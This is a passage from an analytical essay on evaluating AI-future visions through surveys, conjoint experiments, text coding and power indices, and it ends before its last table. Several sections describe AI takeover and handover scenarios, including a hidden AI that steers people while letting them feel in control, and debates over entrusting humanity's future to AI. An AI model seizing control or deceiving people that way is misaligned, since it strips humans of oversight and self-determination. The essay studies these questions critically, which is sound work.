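| Preferred option | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure work keeps its meaning and provides security | Let market forces decide | 66–23 |
| Actively support workers | Let the market adapt | 59–32 |
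| Share decisions about AI | Leave them to companies | 53–35 |
| Public AI infrastructure | Private companies | 50–37 |
| International coordination on AGI | Full US control of its own AI | 49–41 |

Support for protecting workers held up best when questions included trade-offs. Child safety had 90 percent support, but people were split between requiring checks before a product's release and allowing a faster release with monitoring afterwards. Support for international cooperation was weaker still. Axios reports that it fell from 47 to 34 percent when cooperation meant that the United States would give up some control. Yet when a question included no trade-off, 83 percent supported slowing AGI development until people understand the risks better.

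Public infrastructure and community input show the opposite pattern. Few people rated them very important, but public infrastructure and shared decisions were the more popular options when people had to choose. Fathom calls support for equal access "wide but shallow". An indicator's direction and its weight are therefore separate questions. Most Americans may prefer broader control of AI without caring much about it, in which case a measure of ownership concentration would have a clear direction but a small weight.

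### Recovering weights from choices

A conjoint experiment estimates how much weight people give each feature of an option without asking them directly. Researchers describe two options, varying several features at random, and ask which one people prefer. They then work out the weights from many such choices.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method with 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at people's safety or innovation, came from governments or technology companies, and applied nationally or internationally.

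Suppose someone prefers a safety proposal from governments at the national level to an innovation proposal from companies at the international level. We can't tell from this choice alone which feature decided it. But across all 256,302 proposals in the experiment, those aimed at safety had the same mix of other features as those aimed at innovation, so the other features can't explain a difference in how often people chose them. If people chose 56% of safety proposals and 44% of innovation proposals, aiming for safety instead of innovation would raise a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points.

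The actual effect of safety was 12.5 points. Having governments instead of companies write the rules added 2.9 points, as did making the rules international instead of national. If the effects are added together, people would choose a proposal with all three favoured features about 59 percent of the time, and one with none of them about 41 percent. Scaled to sum to 100, the effects give weights of roughly 68 for safety and 16 for each of the others.

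The results by country, in percentage points, look quite different from the average. A dagger marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Governments over companies | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | 1.3† | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 3.0† | 1.6† | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0† | 7.0 |
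| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4† |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

In China, the choice between governments and companies mattered most, while in Britain it mattered about a quarter as much as safety. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in Brazil and South Africa are more open to private authority because their states are less well equipped to govern complex technology. The weights also vary within countries, so a single set of "public" weights would hide disagreement both between and within countries. In an exploratory comparison, people with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs put 8.5 points less weight on safety and 8.6 points more on government authority than people with none of these.

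The averages can also hide division. If half of a population always chose public ownership and the other half always chose private ownership, the measured effect would be zero, just as it would be if nobody cared. An evaluator would need results for separate groups to tell the two situations apart.

The size of an effect also depends on which versions of a feature the researchers compare. Income will probably affect choices a lot if one society guarantees everyone $10,000 a year and the other $40,000, but very little if the amounts are $38,000 and $40,000. A weight from such an experiment therefore applies only to the range people saw. Respondents may have pictured very different institutions when they read broad labels such as "government authorities" and "technology firms".

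Respondents to the online survey chose whichever proposal came first 56 percent of the time, so position affected their choices nearly as much as safety did. This doesn't bias the estimates, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions. About 39 percent of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but the results were similar without them.

Nobody seems to have run this kind of experiment on the four measures, though it would be straightforward. Researchers would ask respondents to choose between two societies that differ in who owns the AI, what everyone receives, how much authority AI systems have and whether citizens can overrule the owners. Suppose, as an invented example, that a power to overrule the owners raised a society's chance of being chosen by 8 percentage points, and each extra $5,000 of yearly income raised it by 4. Respondents would then value that power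 at about $10,000 a year. Bostrom and colleagues' vector field does not specify trade-offs of this kind.

### Who should own AI

In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, the policy analyst Ramamurti describes a Blue Rose Research poll that asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. A plurality said every citizen should own an equal share of these systems. A larger group wanted companies to share AI profits with the public. Among Trump voters, too, broad sharing was more popular than private ownership.

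The two answers differ as votes and dividends do in a company. Some people want the public to get the money without necessarily owning the machines. On control, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that respondents agreed, by a 52-point margin, that decisions about AI should not be left to a small group of private technology companies.

The wording of such questions can push people towards an answer. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), 58 percent preferred helping workers who lose their jobs, even if this limits technology companies' profits. Another 20 percent preferred incentives for those companies to innovate, even if they profit while eliminating American jobs. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, objects that the question presents workers and companies as having opposed interests and ignores workers'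 gains from technology. It also points out that Blue Rose's slides end by testing which messages increase support for Democrats.

The objection is fair for that question, but broad sharing is popular in plainer wording too. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked about a proposed law that would make AI companies transfer 50 percent of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. Support was 69 percent among a random half of respondents, who read that "a Senator" had proposed the law, and 64 percent among the other half, who read that the senator was Bernie Sanders. Among Republicans, support was 59 percent without the name and 48 percent with it, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). An evaluator who asks readers to rate visions should therefore remove the authors' names.

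Support was much lower on other questions. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) offered respondents seven policies to tick, and 40 percent chose the most popular, a tax on AI companies and data centres that would pay a dividend to all Americans. In a Napolitan News Service survey (2025), 36 percent of voters favoured an investment fund owned by the federal government, 37 percent opposed it, and 27 percent were not sure.

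| Survey | Question | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Fathom, early 2026 | A fund that shares AI-generated wealth with the public | 71% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund | 69% or 64% |
| Verasight, July 2026 | A tax on AI companies that pays a dividend, chosen from a list | 40% |
| Napolitan News Service, February 2025 | An investment fund owned by the federal government | 36% |

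These policies differ, and more than a year passed between the first survey and the last. The answer options probably matter as well, since Verasight's June question had no "not sure" option and undecided people had to choose a side. Excluding unsure respondents from the Napolitan survey would raise support to about 49 percent, still far below 69. Ticking a policy on a list also takes more enthusiasm than agreeing to it when asked. Only 10 percent of voters in the Napolitan survey could correctly say what a sovereign wealth fund is, so many answers were probably first reactions to a phrase. Across the surveys, most people with a view prefer some sharing of AI's gains, but the results vary too much to set a precise weight for that preference.

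### Choosing whole futures, and futures with conscious AI

People can also choose between complete societies. Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* describes twelve scenarios, and the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, asked readers which one they preferred. Tegmark (2017) reported the first 14,866 responses in *Superintelligence survey*. He also asked whether people wanted superintelligence at all, and who should be in control if it arrives.

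The survey drew many responses, but people chose whether to take part, and many had probably found it through the book. If 20 percent of the population preferred a scenario in which AI runs everything, and these people were four times as likely as others to respond, they would make up half of the responses, however many there were. A choice between whole scenarios also doesn't show which feature attracted people. Someone might pick a scenario for its wealth but dislike its government, which a conjoint experiment could detect.

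Tegmark also asked whether people would want an AI helper to be conscious. In a more systematic study, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 about subjective experience in AI, which they defined as the ability to perceive and feel things from a point of view of one's own. The typical member of the public saw a 5 percent chance that some AI system already had it and a 60 percent chance that one would by 2100. The researchers' typical answers were 1 and 70 percent.

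Both groups thought that an AI system with subjective experience should have duties, such as honesty and accountability for its actions. They were much less willing to give it political rights such as citizenship or a vote, and they were divided on whether people should protect its welfare for its own sake. Support for protecting such systems was closer to support for protecting businesses than to support for protecting animals. In a society built on these views, AI systems would have obligations to people but little say over the rules. Relational egalitarians would reject this arrangement if the AI systems had moral standing.

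Forty-one percent of the public agreed that developers should never build such systems, and 31 percent disagreed. Among the researchers, 17 percent agreed and 59 percent disagreed. If the researchers who would build a vision disagree this much with the public who would live in it, an evaluator needs to say whose preferences set the weights. Opinions may also have changed since 2024, because millions more people now talk to AI systems, and Kirk and colleagues' experiment showed that a warmer manner alone makes people more inclined to think AI is conscious.

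Surveys of what people expect need to be treated separately from surveys of what they want. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2025), in *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, analysed what 2,401 Americans expected, in 2021 and 2023, of a future in which sentient AI was common. The questions included whether people would exploit AI labour, treat AI systems cruelly and campaign for their rights, and the answers were mixed. Someone who predicts that people will exploit sentient AI may be horrified by the idea. An evaluator who read such forecasts as wishes would score the indicator in the wrong direction.

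### How much control workers want

Work is where people have the most practical experience of sharing tasks with AI. In 2025, Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford University surveyed 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Their Human Agency Scale runs from 1, where AI does the task alone, through 3, an equal partnership, to 5, where the task can't succeed without continuous human involvement.

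In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. But for about 46 percent of tasks, workers welcomed the idea of AI doing the work for them, often because the tasks were repetitive and left them less time for other work. AI experts rated how much human involvement the same tasks needed, and on nearly half of them workers wanted more than the experts thought necessary. The experts were judging the AI of 2025, so experts today would probably think even less human involvement is necessary.

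The scale solves a problem with many measures of control over AI, which treat more human involvement as better. A worker who is glad to hand over invoices loses nothing by it. An evaluator could instead measure the gap between the level of involvement people want and the level they have. Suppose a nurse wants level 4 for talking to patients and level 1 for paperwork. If a hospital puts AI in charge of both, the gap is three levels for talking to patients and zero for paperwork. If it keeps both at level 4, it scores higher on human involvement, but the gap for paperwork is three levels.

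Measuring the distance between the AI use people want and the AI use they have can mislead, because people's wishes can change. If employers gradually persuade nurses that AI should talk to patients, the distance shrinks to zero without any change at the hospital. An evaluator would therefore have to record the levels people want as well as the distance, and check whether those levels have changed.

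### Preferences formed under present conditions

The same weakness affects the preference for guaranteed jobs. Every participant in Global Dialogues lives in a society where most adults depend on work for income, status and much of their social contact. Because this is true of all respondents, comparing rich with poor, or Africa with Europe, can't show how much it shapes their answers. A preference that holds in every region might reflect something permanent about human beings or a condition that every region shares.

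Fixed questions can also keep people from imagining other futures. Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026) asked nearly 1,000 voters to say in their own words how people should earn a living and find purpose if AI keeps doing more of the work. Many named care and human connection, or skilled trades. Some questioned whether livelihoods should still be based on earned income, an answer that neither "guaranteed jobs" nor "guaranteed income" fully expresses.

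Preferences will also change as AI changes. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to harm them personally put more weight on safety. They compare this to nuclear power, where accidents have sharply changed public opinion. A serious AI accident, or ten years without one, could alter the weights considerably. The weights should therefore carry a date, and researchers would have to repeat the survey to keep them current.

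Deliberation offers a partial answer. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, researchers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefings, let them question experts and argue in small groups, and then survey them again. The second set of answers is meant to show what the public would think if it had time and good information. According to a report from the Global Assembly, a citizens' assembly on climate change, well-run assemblies tend to produce policies based on evidence, and the public sees the results as legitimate because a representative sample of people, not politicians, made them.

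Deliberation is likely to help most where people's answers depend on knowledge they lack. A group that spent a weekend learning what a sovereign wealth fund is would have more settled views about one than the voters in the Napolitan survey, most of whom did not claim to know what it was. Global Dialogues includes a little deliberation by showing participants other people's reasons, although reading and voting on statements is much less demanding than arguing face to face.

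But a change of mind after a discussion isn't always an improvement. Whoever writes an assembly's briefings has some of the persuasive power that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in AI. Organisers could check for this influence by randomly assigning groups to briefings written by rival teams. Similar conclusions across the groups would be much more convincing than a large change of opinion in a single group.

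Discussion also can't show people what life in another society would be like. A trial could get a little closer. Suppose researchers choose 1,000 people at random from a group of 2,000 and pay them a guaranteed income for five years. Afterwards, they ask all 2,000 to choose between the jobs society and the income society. If 39 percent of the unpaid group and 60 percent of the paid group chose income, the experience of receiving it would account for about 21 percentage points. But the paid group's friends and neighbours would still go to work, so the group wouldn't learn what it is like to live in a society where hardly anyone works.

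Even an informed and experienced public could choose badly. Majorities have supported slavery and denied women the vote, and most people might favor a vision in which 90 percent prosper by exploiting the other 10 percent. Surveys also leave out people who aren't born yet and any AI systems that have moral standing, although the result would affect both. A utilitarian would therefore treat preferences as fallible evidence about welfare.

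For people who value self-determination in itself, a society's own choice counts in favour of a future even if outsiders think another would be better. But survey answers aren't that kind of choice. The people who ticked "guaranteed jobs" weren't deciding anything and wouldn't have to live with the outcome, and the 39 percent who preferred a guaranteed income had no chance to persuade them or to ask for a society that offered both.

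## Comparisons of the visions' own texts and scenarios

A survey question has to describe a whole society in a sentence or two, but written visions are usually much longer. Researchers can compare them by recording answers to the same questions about each text, which social scientists call coding. Coding shows what authors promise and what they leave out, but not whether the society they describe could exist.

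### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) describes an early and well-known set of twelve scenarios for the world long after the race to build AGI. He chose them to span the range of possibilities, not to recommend them, and he lists drawbacks even for the attractive ones. He also tabulates whether humans exist in each scenario, who is in control, and whether people are safe and happy, among other properties. The table below covers the first two, with answers that follow from his descriptions.

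| Scenario | What happens | Superintelligence exists | Humans exist | Humans in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, machines and hybrids coexist under property rights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI enforces strict rules that most people welcome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Egalitarian utopia | People abolish property and receive a guaranteed income | No | Yes | Yes |
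| Gatekeeper | An AI stops anyone from building a rival superintelligence and otherwise stays out of the way | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Protector god | A hidden AI looks after people and lets them feel in charge | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Enslaved god | People confine a superintelligent AI and use what it produces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conquerors | AI takes over and gets rid of humans | Yes | No | – |
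| Descendants | AI replaces humans, who see it as a worthy heir | Yes | No | – |
| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state bans some AI research | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reversion | People return to life without modern technology | No | Yes | Yes |
| Self-destruction | Humans die out first, for example through nuclear war | No | No | – |

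Humans are in control in four of Tegmark's scenarios, including both a society with a guaranteed income for all and a police state. As an indicator, human control doesn't distinguish between these two because it doesn't specify which humans are in control. In the enslaved god scenario, Tegmark thinks the AI's controllers could create a world without disease or poverty, or could force other people to fight as gladiators. The concentration of control over the AI would matter far more there than the fact that the controllers were human.

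Tegmark also asks readers seven questions about the future they want. The questions cover superintelligence, human survival, control, conscious AI, happiness and suffering, the spread of life into space, and whether a civilisation needs a greater purpose. None is about who should own the machines or how to divide what they produce, even though the libertarian utopia protects private property and the egalitarian utopia abolishes it.

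The length of a description can also change how a coder reads it. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) sums up each scenario in one sentence, and its sentence on the libertarian utopia mentions only peaceful coexistence thanks to property rights. In the book, Tegmark adds that some people there may live in "squalor and indentured servitude", and that a psychopath could legally torture a digital copy of an enemy's mind. Someone who coded only the summary would record a safe society. When Tegmark polled readers on the scenarios, the survey page linked to this summary, so some respondents may have judged each scenario by a single sentence.

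### Three manifestos and nine strategies

Later comparisons use real political texts. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines one text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) represents people who fear that AI will cause human extinction. The investor Marc Andreessen represents accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critics who focus on present harms such as surveillance and racial bias.

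The researchers read each text for its vision of the future, its values and social order, the role of science and technology, and how far people can still change what happens. They interpreted the texts instead of scoring them.

| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future | Superintelligence wipes out humanity unless governments halt or strictly limit it | Growth and abundance without limit | Communities shape technology and may refuse it |
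| Values and social order | Safety and survival; whoever controls AI gains briefly, then everyone loses | Ambition and merit; entrepreneurs lead and regulators get in the way | Care and solidarity; power moves to marginalised people |
| Science and technology | AI takes over research and leaves people behind | The source of growth and moral progress | Never neutral, and not always the answer |
| Who can change the course | Governments acting together, and soon | Entrepreneurs in free markets | Communities organising from below |

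Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each of the three camps treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its solution, which makes other policies look pointless. They would prefer governments to watch what AI systems actually do and adjust the rules as they learn.

The finding depends on a definition of determinism broad enough to include conditional predictions. MIRI and DAIR make such predictions, but so does a doctor who says that a patient will die without surgery, and that doctor isn't a fatalist. If the researchers had asked only whether people can still change the outcome, the answer for all three texts would have been yes, and the camps would have differed in whom they trust to change it.

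The texts also have different purposes. MIRI's describes a danger, and DAIR's explains how the institute does research, including a rule that participants should be paid. Andreessen's comes closest to describing a good society, in which he expects markets to provide for everyone. A coder would find little in any of the three about how the AI surplus would be divided.

In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) compare nine broad strategies for getting through the arrival of powerful AI, rather than the futures that might follow. The strategies differ in how much governments get involved, how centralised AI development is, and how the great powers deal with each other. Delaney and colleagues rate each strategy red, yellow or green for feasibility and for its effect on three dangers: a takeover by misaligned AI,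 a war over AI, and a small group using AI to concentrate power. They describe the ratings as subjective.

Delaney and colleagues then looked for policies that make sense under many strategies. Better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable under almost all of them, while a larger American lead over China looks less valuable under strategies that try to preserve a balance of power. They also list the factual questions that divide the strategies, such as how fast AI will progress, because people who want the same outcome may choose different strategies if they answer these questions differently.

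Only one of their rating criteria, the concentration of power, is close to the four measures, but their method would work for the measures too. For example, publishing who owns the world's AI chips would be useful under nearly any vision, while a legal limit on how many chips one company may own would help bring about some visions and rule out others.

### Five visions on the four measures

Three of the five visions coded here are Tegmark's libertarian utopia, egalitarian utopia and protector god.

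In the fourth, *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) wants governments to prevent AGI, which he defines as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. People would instead use "Tool AI", powerful systems that avoid this combination and stay under human control.

The last one comes from the writer Ramez Naam, whose *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026) contrasts a "Singleton" world, in which trustworthy people build a single AI of enormous power, with a "Plural" world, in which almost everyone has access to powerful AI. The table covers the Plural world because Naam favours it.

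Each cell records only what the author states, with a few quoted words where they help. "Silent" means that the author gives no answer.

| Vision | Ownership concentration | Distribution of the surplus | Human-AI relations | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Competing AIs own most of the zones where nearly all computation happens; people own some land | AIs are vastly richer; people who sold them land receive an income for ever | Property rights cover "all intelligent entities" | People make rules for their own zones, but "no other entities can challenge" the AIs' power |
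| Egalitarian utopia | Nobody owns designs or goods; silent on who directs the robots | Everyone gets an income "high enough to meet any reasonable needs" | Robots do nearly all the work and have no rights | Humans are "the masters of their own destiny" |
| Protector god | Silent | Silent | A hidden AI watches everyone and nudges events | The AI preserves people's "feeling of being in control" |
| Aguirre's Tool AI society | Public and non-profit developers; a public fund holds "significant fractions of large AI companies" | Dividends from the fund, and "some form of universal basic assets or income" | AI is a tool "under meaningful human control" | Any move to AGI waits for "a meaningful global dialogue" |
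| Naam's Plural world | Silent; promises "broad, democratized access" | Silent | Silent | Widely spread AI prevents "over-concentration of power" |

Five of the twenty cells record no position, and four of these concern ownership or the surplus. Every author addresses self-determination. Five visions are too few to establish a general pattern, but Tegmark's seven questions also leave out ownership and the surplus.

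A vision may leave out a topic for several reasons. Naam's essay is only a few hundred words long, so there may have been no room for economics. Tegmark may have thought that property would hardly matter in a world with an all-powerful guardian. A coder can test whether an omission matters by imagining two very different answers and checking whether the rest of the description still holds. In Tegmark's protector god scenario, one family could own all the farmland, or every village could own its own. His account fits both, because the AI stays hidden and mostly lets people make their own decisions. The omission therefore leaves open a real difference between two societies.

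The same test applies to Naam's Plural world, where five companies own most of the world's AI computing power but anyone with an internet connection can use a chatbot. The owners could end this access, and republican political theorists would count that power as domination.

Gaps are easier to miss when a vision covers a topic only in part. Tegmark's egalitarian utopia has abolished property, but its citizens still spend part of their income on rent, and he doesn't say who collects it. He also doesn't say who directs the robots that build everything. Whoever does would have great power, with no property owners to counterbalance it. The share held by the ten largest owners would be a meaningless indicator here, since nobody officially owns anything.

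The table also shows that visions can make similar promises but carry them out differently. Both utopias include a guaranteed income. In the egalitarian one, the government pays it to each person. In the libertarian one, AIs pay it in exchange for land, so people whose families had no land to sell may get nothing. An evaluator who checked only whether a vision mentions a guaranteed income would score the two the same.

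The protector god scenario's entry on self-determination depends on whether the term means feeling in control or actually having control. People there feel in control, but a being they can't see or remove decides which disasters to prevent and which inventions to allow, and to stay hidden it lets some avoidable suffering happen. In one respect they have less actual control than people in the benevolent dictatorship, because they can't object to a ruler they don't know about.

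### The dispute over handover

Two recent disputes are each largely about one of the four measures. The first concerns "handover", the idea that humanity should entrust its future to a benevolent AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many people in San Francisco's AI circles see this as one of the better outcomes. Someone who builds AI at a large company told Teslo that handover wasn't his preferred outcome, but that it was much better than everyone dying.

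Teslo objects that people in such a world would be well looked after but would no longer decide where their civilisation was going. It is hard to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to such a world. One of the essay's main examples is the blogger Scott Alexander, whom Teslo reads as favouring a version in which people wait until they are satisfied that an AI is fully aligned, then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

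Part of the disagreement is factual. Alexander's proposal depends on people being able to tell that the AI is aligned, and Teslo doubts that they could. The rest is about values, since people who value self-determination for its own sake would object even if they were certain of the AI's goodwill.

Tegmark's benevolent dictator scenario describes a handover in detail. The AI divides the Earth into sectors for learning, art, parties, different religions and so on, and people can move between them. If two women fall in love in a sector that punishes homosexuality, the AI lets them choose between prison and permanent banishment, which may mean never seeing their old friends again. People who want more say over their society keep quiet because they know challenging the AI would be suicidal.

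This society would score fairly high on self-determination, perhaps above many present countries, if a coder measured it by the right to leave, but it would get the lowest possible score if the coder measured it by the power to change the rules. Tegmark adds that many people there find their lives pleasant but pointless, because the AI has already made every discovery they could make. Neither measure would capture this, which supports including a separate indicator for meaningful activity.

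Another argument for handover appeals to openness. In an essay on handover, Forethought warns against AI systems that lock in the moral beliefs of people alive today, some of which are probably badly wrong. On this view, any handover should be to AI systems that think carefully about ethics and act on their conclusions, even when these depart from current practice. Such a society could keep changing course for centuries, but people wouldn't direct the changes. An indicator of how easily a society can change should also measure who can change it. Otherwise, it would count this handover as a success for self-determination.

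Preference extrapolation, in which the AI does what people would want after long reflection, may not avoid the problem, because control could be one of the things they would want. People try to stay alive, gather resources and understand their surroundings, and all of these give them more control. If humanity would want, on reflection, to run its own affairs, an AI that ruled in order to fulfil humanity's wishes would have to violate one of them. By this reasoning, even a peaceful and comfortable handover would be a failure.

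The argument is weakest in its step from individuals to humanity. Someone who insists on choosing her own job may not mind whether people or machines set interest rates, and citizens already give governments a great deal of control in exchange for safety. An AI that took people's wish for control seriously might also choose to do very little, like Tegmark's gatekeeper.

Aguirre's position shows that the two sides are closer than they look. He argues for keeping AI under human control, but allows that people may one day decide to let machines run the world if they become convinced that the machines would do it better and treat them well. Humanity would have to make that decision together, with a deep scientific understanding of AI, instead of leaving it to a race between companies. An evaluator should therefore code both whether a handover happened and who decided on it.

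### One AI or many

Naam's choice between one AI and many is about how concentrated ownership and control should be. Naam defends the Plural world by arguing from history that societies with dispersed power have lasted and have done the most for their people's freedom and well-being, while concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the past century. Because fear of a runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments, Naam concludes that those who want a single AI have to provide very strong evidence. Naam accepts that the Plural world will have accidents and malicious use.

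A reader replied beneath the essay that diversity isn't good in itself, giving the example of a world with many kinds of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. History is also a limited guide, since no past society contained machines more capable than its people. Aguirre shares Naam's fear of concentrated power but doubts that openly published models would solve the problem. People can remove the safety measures from such models, and free operating systems haven't ended the dominance of Microsoft, Apple and Google.

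People may not be free to choose whether one group or many control advanced AI. Tegmark explains that this could depend on how quickly AI improves. If AI goes from below human ability to far above it within days, whoever gets there first could take over before anyone else copied the technology, whereas competitors would have time to catch up if it took decades. When many companies sell equally good AI, competition pushes prices down almost to the cost of running it, so the surplus reaches people as cheap services instead of collecting as profit.

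Counting AIs is different from counting the people who control them. Tegmark's libertarian utopia has many competing superintelligences, but no human can challenge any of them. Naam's argument depends on many people controlling AI, which a large number of systems doesn't guarantee.

Counting companies can also mislead. Suppose ten companies each have a tenth of the market, and all run copies of one developer's model. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is 1,000 when measured by company but 10,000 when measured by model. If the model had a hidden flaw or a political leaning, all ten companies would pass it on to their customers.

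### Judgement, vagueness and missing paths

Two careful readers will sometimes code the same text differently, and researchers can measure how often. Suppose two coders mark each of the table's twenty cells as high, low or silent, and agree on 14 of them, or 70 percent. They would agree on some cells even if they marked at random. If each uses "high" eight times, "low" seven times and "silent" five times, the expected agreement by chance is

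(8/20)² + (7/20)² + (5/20)² = 34.5%

A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the coders achieved:

kappa = (0.70 − 0.345) / (1 − 0.345) = 0.54

A value of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least about 0.7, so these coders would need clearer rules. They could code the feeling of control and actual control separately, which would resolve many of their disagreements about the protector god.

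Agreement between coders doesn't help when the text is vague. Aguirre suggests that the public could own "significant fractions" of large AI companies, which might mean 5 percent or 50. In the earlier example of an economy transformed by AI, a public fund with 5 percent of all capital would leave everyone outside the richest tenth with about 44 percent of national income, while a fund with 50 percent would leave them with 66 percent. The phrase covers both a slight change from having no fund and a return to their share before AI, so the entry should be a range.

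Coders also have to decide whose view a passage expresses. The egalitarian utopia comes from Marshall Brain's 2003 novel *Manna*, which Tegmark retells and then criticises. Tegmark points out that its hard-working robots live like slaves, whereas the people in the story take for granted that robots have no consciousness. The table's entry on robots without rights therefore mixes Brain's vision with Tegmark's critical reading of it. Coding the novel directly might give a different result.

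Authors may also reject what readers infer from their work. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recently denied that he or his company supports handover. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer such support from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders of the company. Coders would fill in the self-determination cell differently depending on whether they relied on the denial or the inference. It would be fairest to record the author's latest explicit statement and list the passages that seem to conflict with it.

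Finally, many visions describe an end state without explaining how to reach or maintain it. Tegmark doubts that the egalitarian utopia would last. *Manna* never explains why its society has no superintelligence, though its technology is heading towards one, which could end human control. The libertarian utopia's human-only zones might not survive either. Its AIs could persuade people to sell their land, perhaps by offering to save a sick child, and falling birth rates could eliminate the remaining zones within a few thousand years. A coder who treats either utopia as permanent will rate its self-determination too highly.

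Aguirre is unusual in describing the steps toward his preferred future more precisely than the future itself. He would limit the training of any AI model to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and its running speed to 10²⁰ operations a second. The United States would first pause larger training runs, then register and license AI development, and then negotiate an international agency like the one that oversees nuclear energy. He concedes that these limits will become harder to maintain as chips get cheaper. He gives no figures for the size of the public fund, the dividend or the basic income, so an evaluator could more easily check whether governments were following his plan than whether it had produced the society he wants.

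His plan also separates ownership from control. Companies would still own their chips, but the largest clusters would need regular permission from a remote overseer to run. Aguirre admits that this resembles nationalising computing power. Someone coding the plan by ownership alone would record private companies with a public stake and miss the overseer's power to shut down the largest clusters.

Some newer visions consist almost entirely of a path to a good future. One is *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, whose earlier scenario ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the new scenario, the United States and China agree to ban runaway improvement in AI and verify that both comply. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade in which people work on alignment, spread the technology's power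 widely and keep the process reversible.

An evaluator could code such a vision once for each stage. Self-determination might be high in 2035, while people can still turn back, and much lower in 2045 if superintelligence has made turning back impossible. Visions that describe only an end state have just one stage to code.

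## Index building: combining the measures into one comparison

An evaluator who has coded several visions has four entries for each, and the same vision will rarely do best on all four. One way to choose between the visions is to build a composite index, a single number made by putting the indicators on a common scale, weighting them and adding them up. Governments and journalists use such indices to rank countries, and researchers have sketched one for power over AI.

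### The AI Power Disparity Index

In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025) propose tracking who has power over whom as AI spreads. They build on the political scientist Robert Dahl, who held that one party has power over another if it can make the other act differently. Because power in this sense belongs to a relationship, they reject a single number for a company's total power and would instead describe each relationship on six dimensions. The example in the table is invented.

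| Dimension | Meaning | A technology company and a university laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Resources that A can draw on | The company's money and computing power |
| Means | How A uses them | It offers free computing time for some projects |
| Scope | What A can affect in B's behaviour | The laboratory's choice of research topics |
| Degree | How far A changes the probability of an action | The chance that the laboratory picks the company's topic rises from 30 to 70 percent |
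| Cost to A | What the influence costs A | The price of the computing time |
| Cost to B | What complying costs B | Other projects that the laboratory gives up |

Kim and colleagues name four groups of actors: academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. Each group can have power over the other three, which makes twelve relationships and 72 entries. They expect to split up the groups, since the technology sector includes both giant companies and tiny start-ups, and this would add more relationships and entries.

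The index is so far a framework without scores. To produce them, Kim and colleagues recommend a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds. The experts would first discuss whether the index makes sense. Later they would settle which groups to include, which indicators and data to use, and whether figures for different dimensions are comparable. After each round the organisers would summarise the answers and show how much support each idea had, stopping once the answers no longer changed. Anonymity helps because the experts have power over each other too, and someone from a small charity might defer to a famous professor in a meeting. But experts can still settle on a wrong answer, and the result depends heavily on who takes part. The organisers would start with people they know and then recruit others to make the group more balanced.

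The index would cover part of self-determination, as well as ownership of AI as a basis of power. Kim and colleagues limit it to power that somebody exercises, which leaves out the unused power that most concerns republican theorists. They also treat only people and organisations as actors, so an evaluator couldn't use the index to describe Tegmark's benevolent dictator scenario, in which an AI holds nearly all the power.

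The index also doesn't define higher or lower scores as better. Kim and colleagues don't want to reduce every disparity to zero, since governments, for example, should have more power than companies over regulation. Readers would have to decide which disparities are bad.

### Four invented visions

Kim and colleagues plan to build their AI Power Disparity Index using the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. So far they have taken only the first of its ten steps, developing a theory of what to measure. The later steps of scaling, weighting and adding up the measures matter more for comparing visions, because each can change which vision ranks first.

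The four visions in the next table are invented. Higher scores are better, and 1 is the highest.

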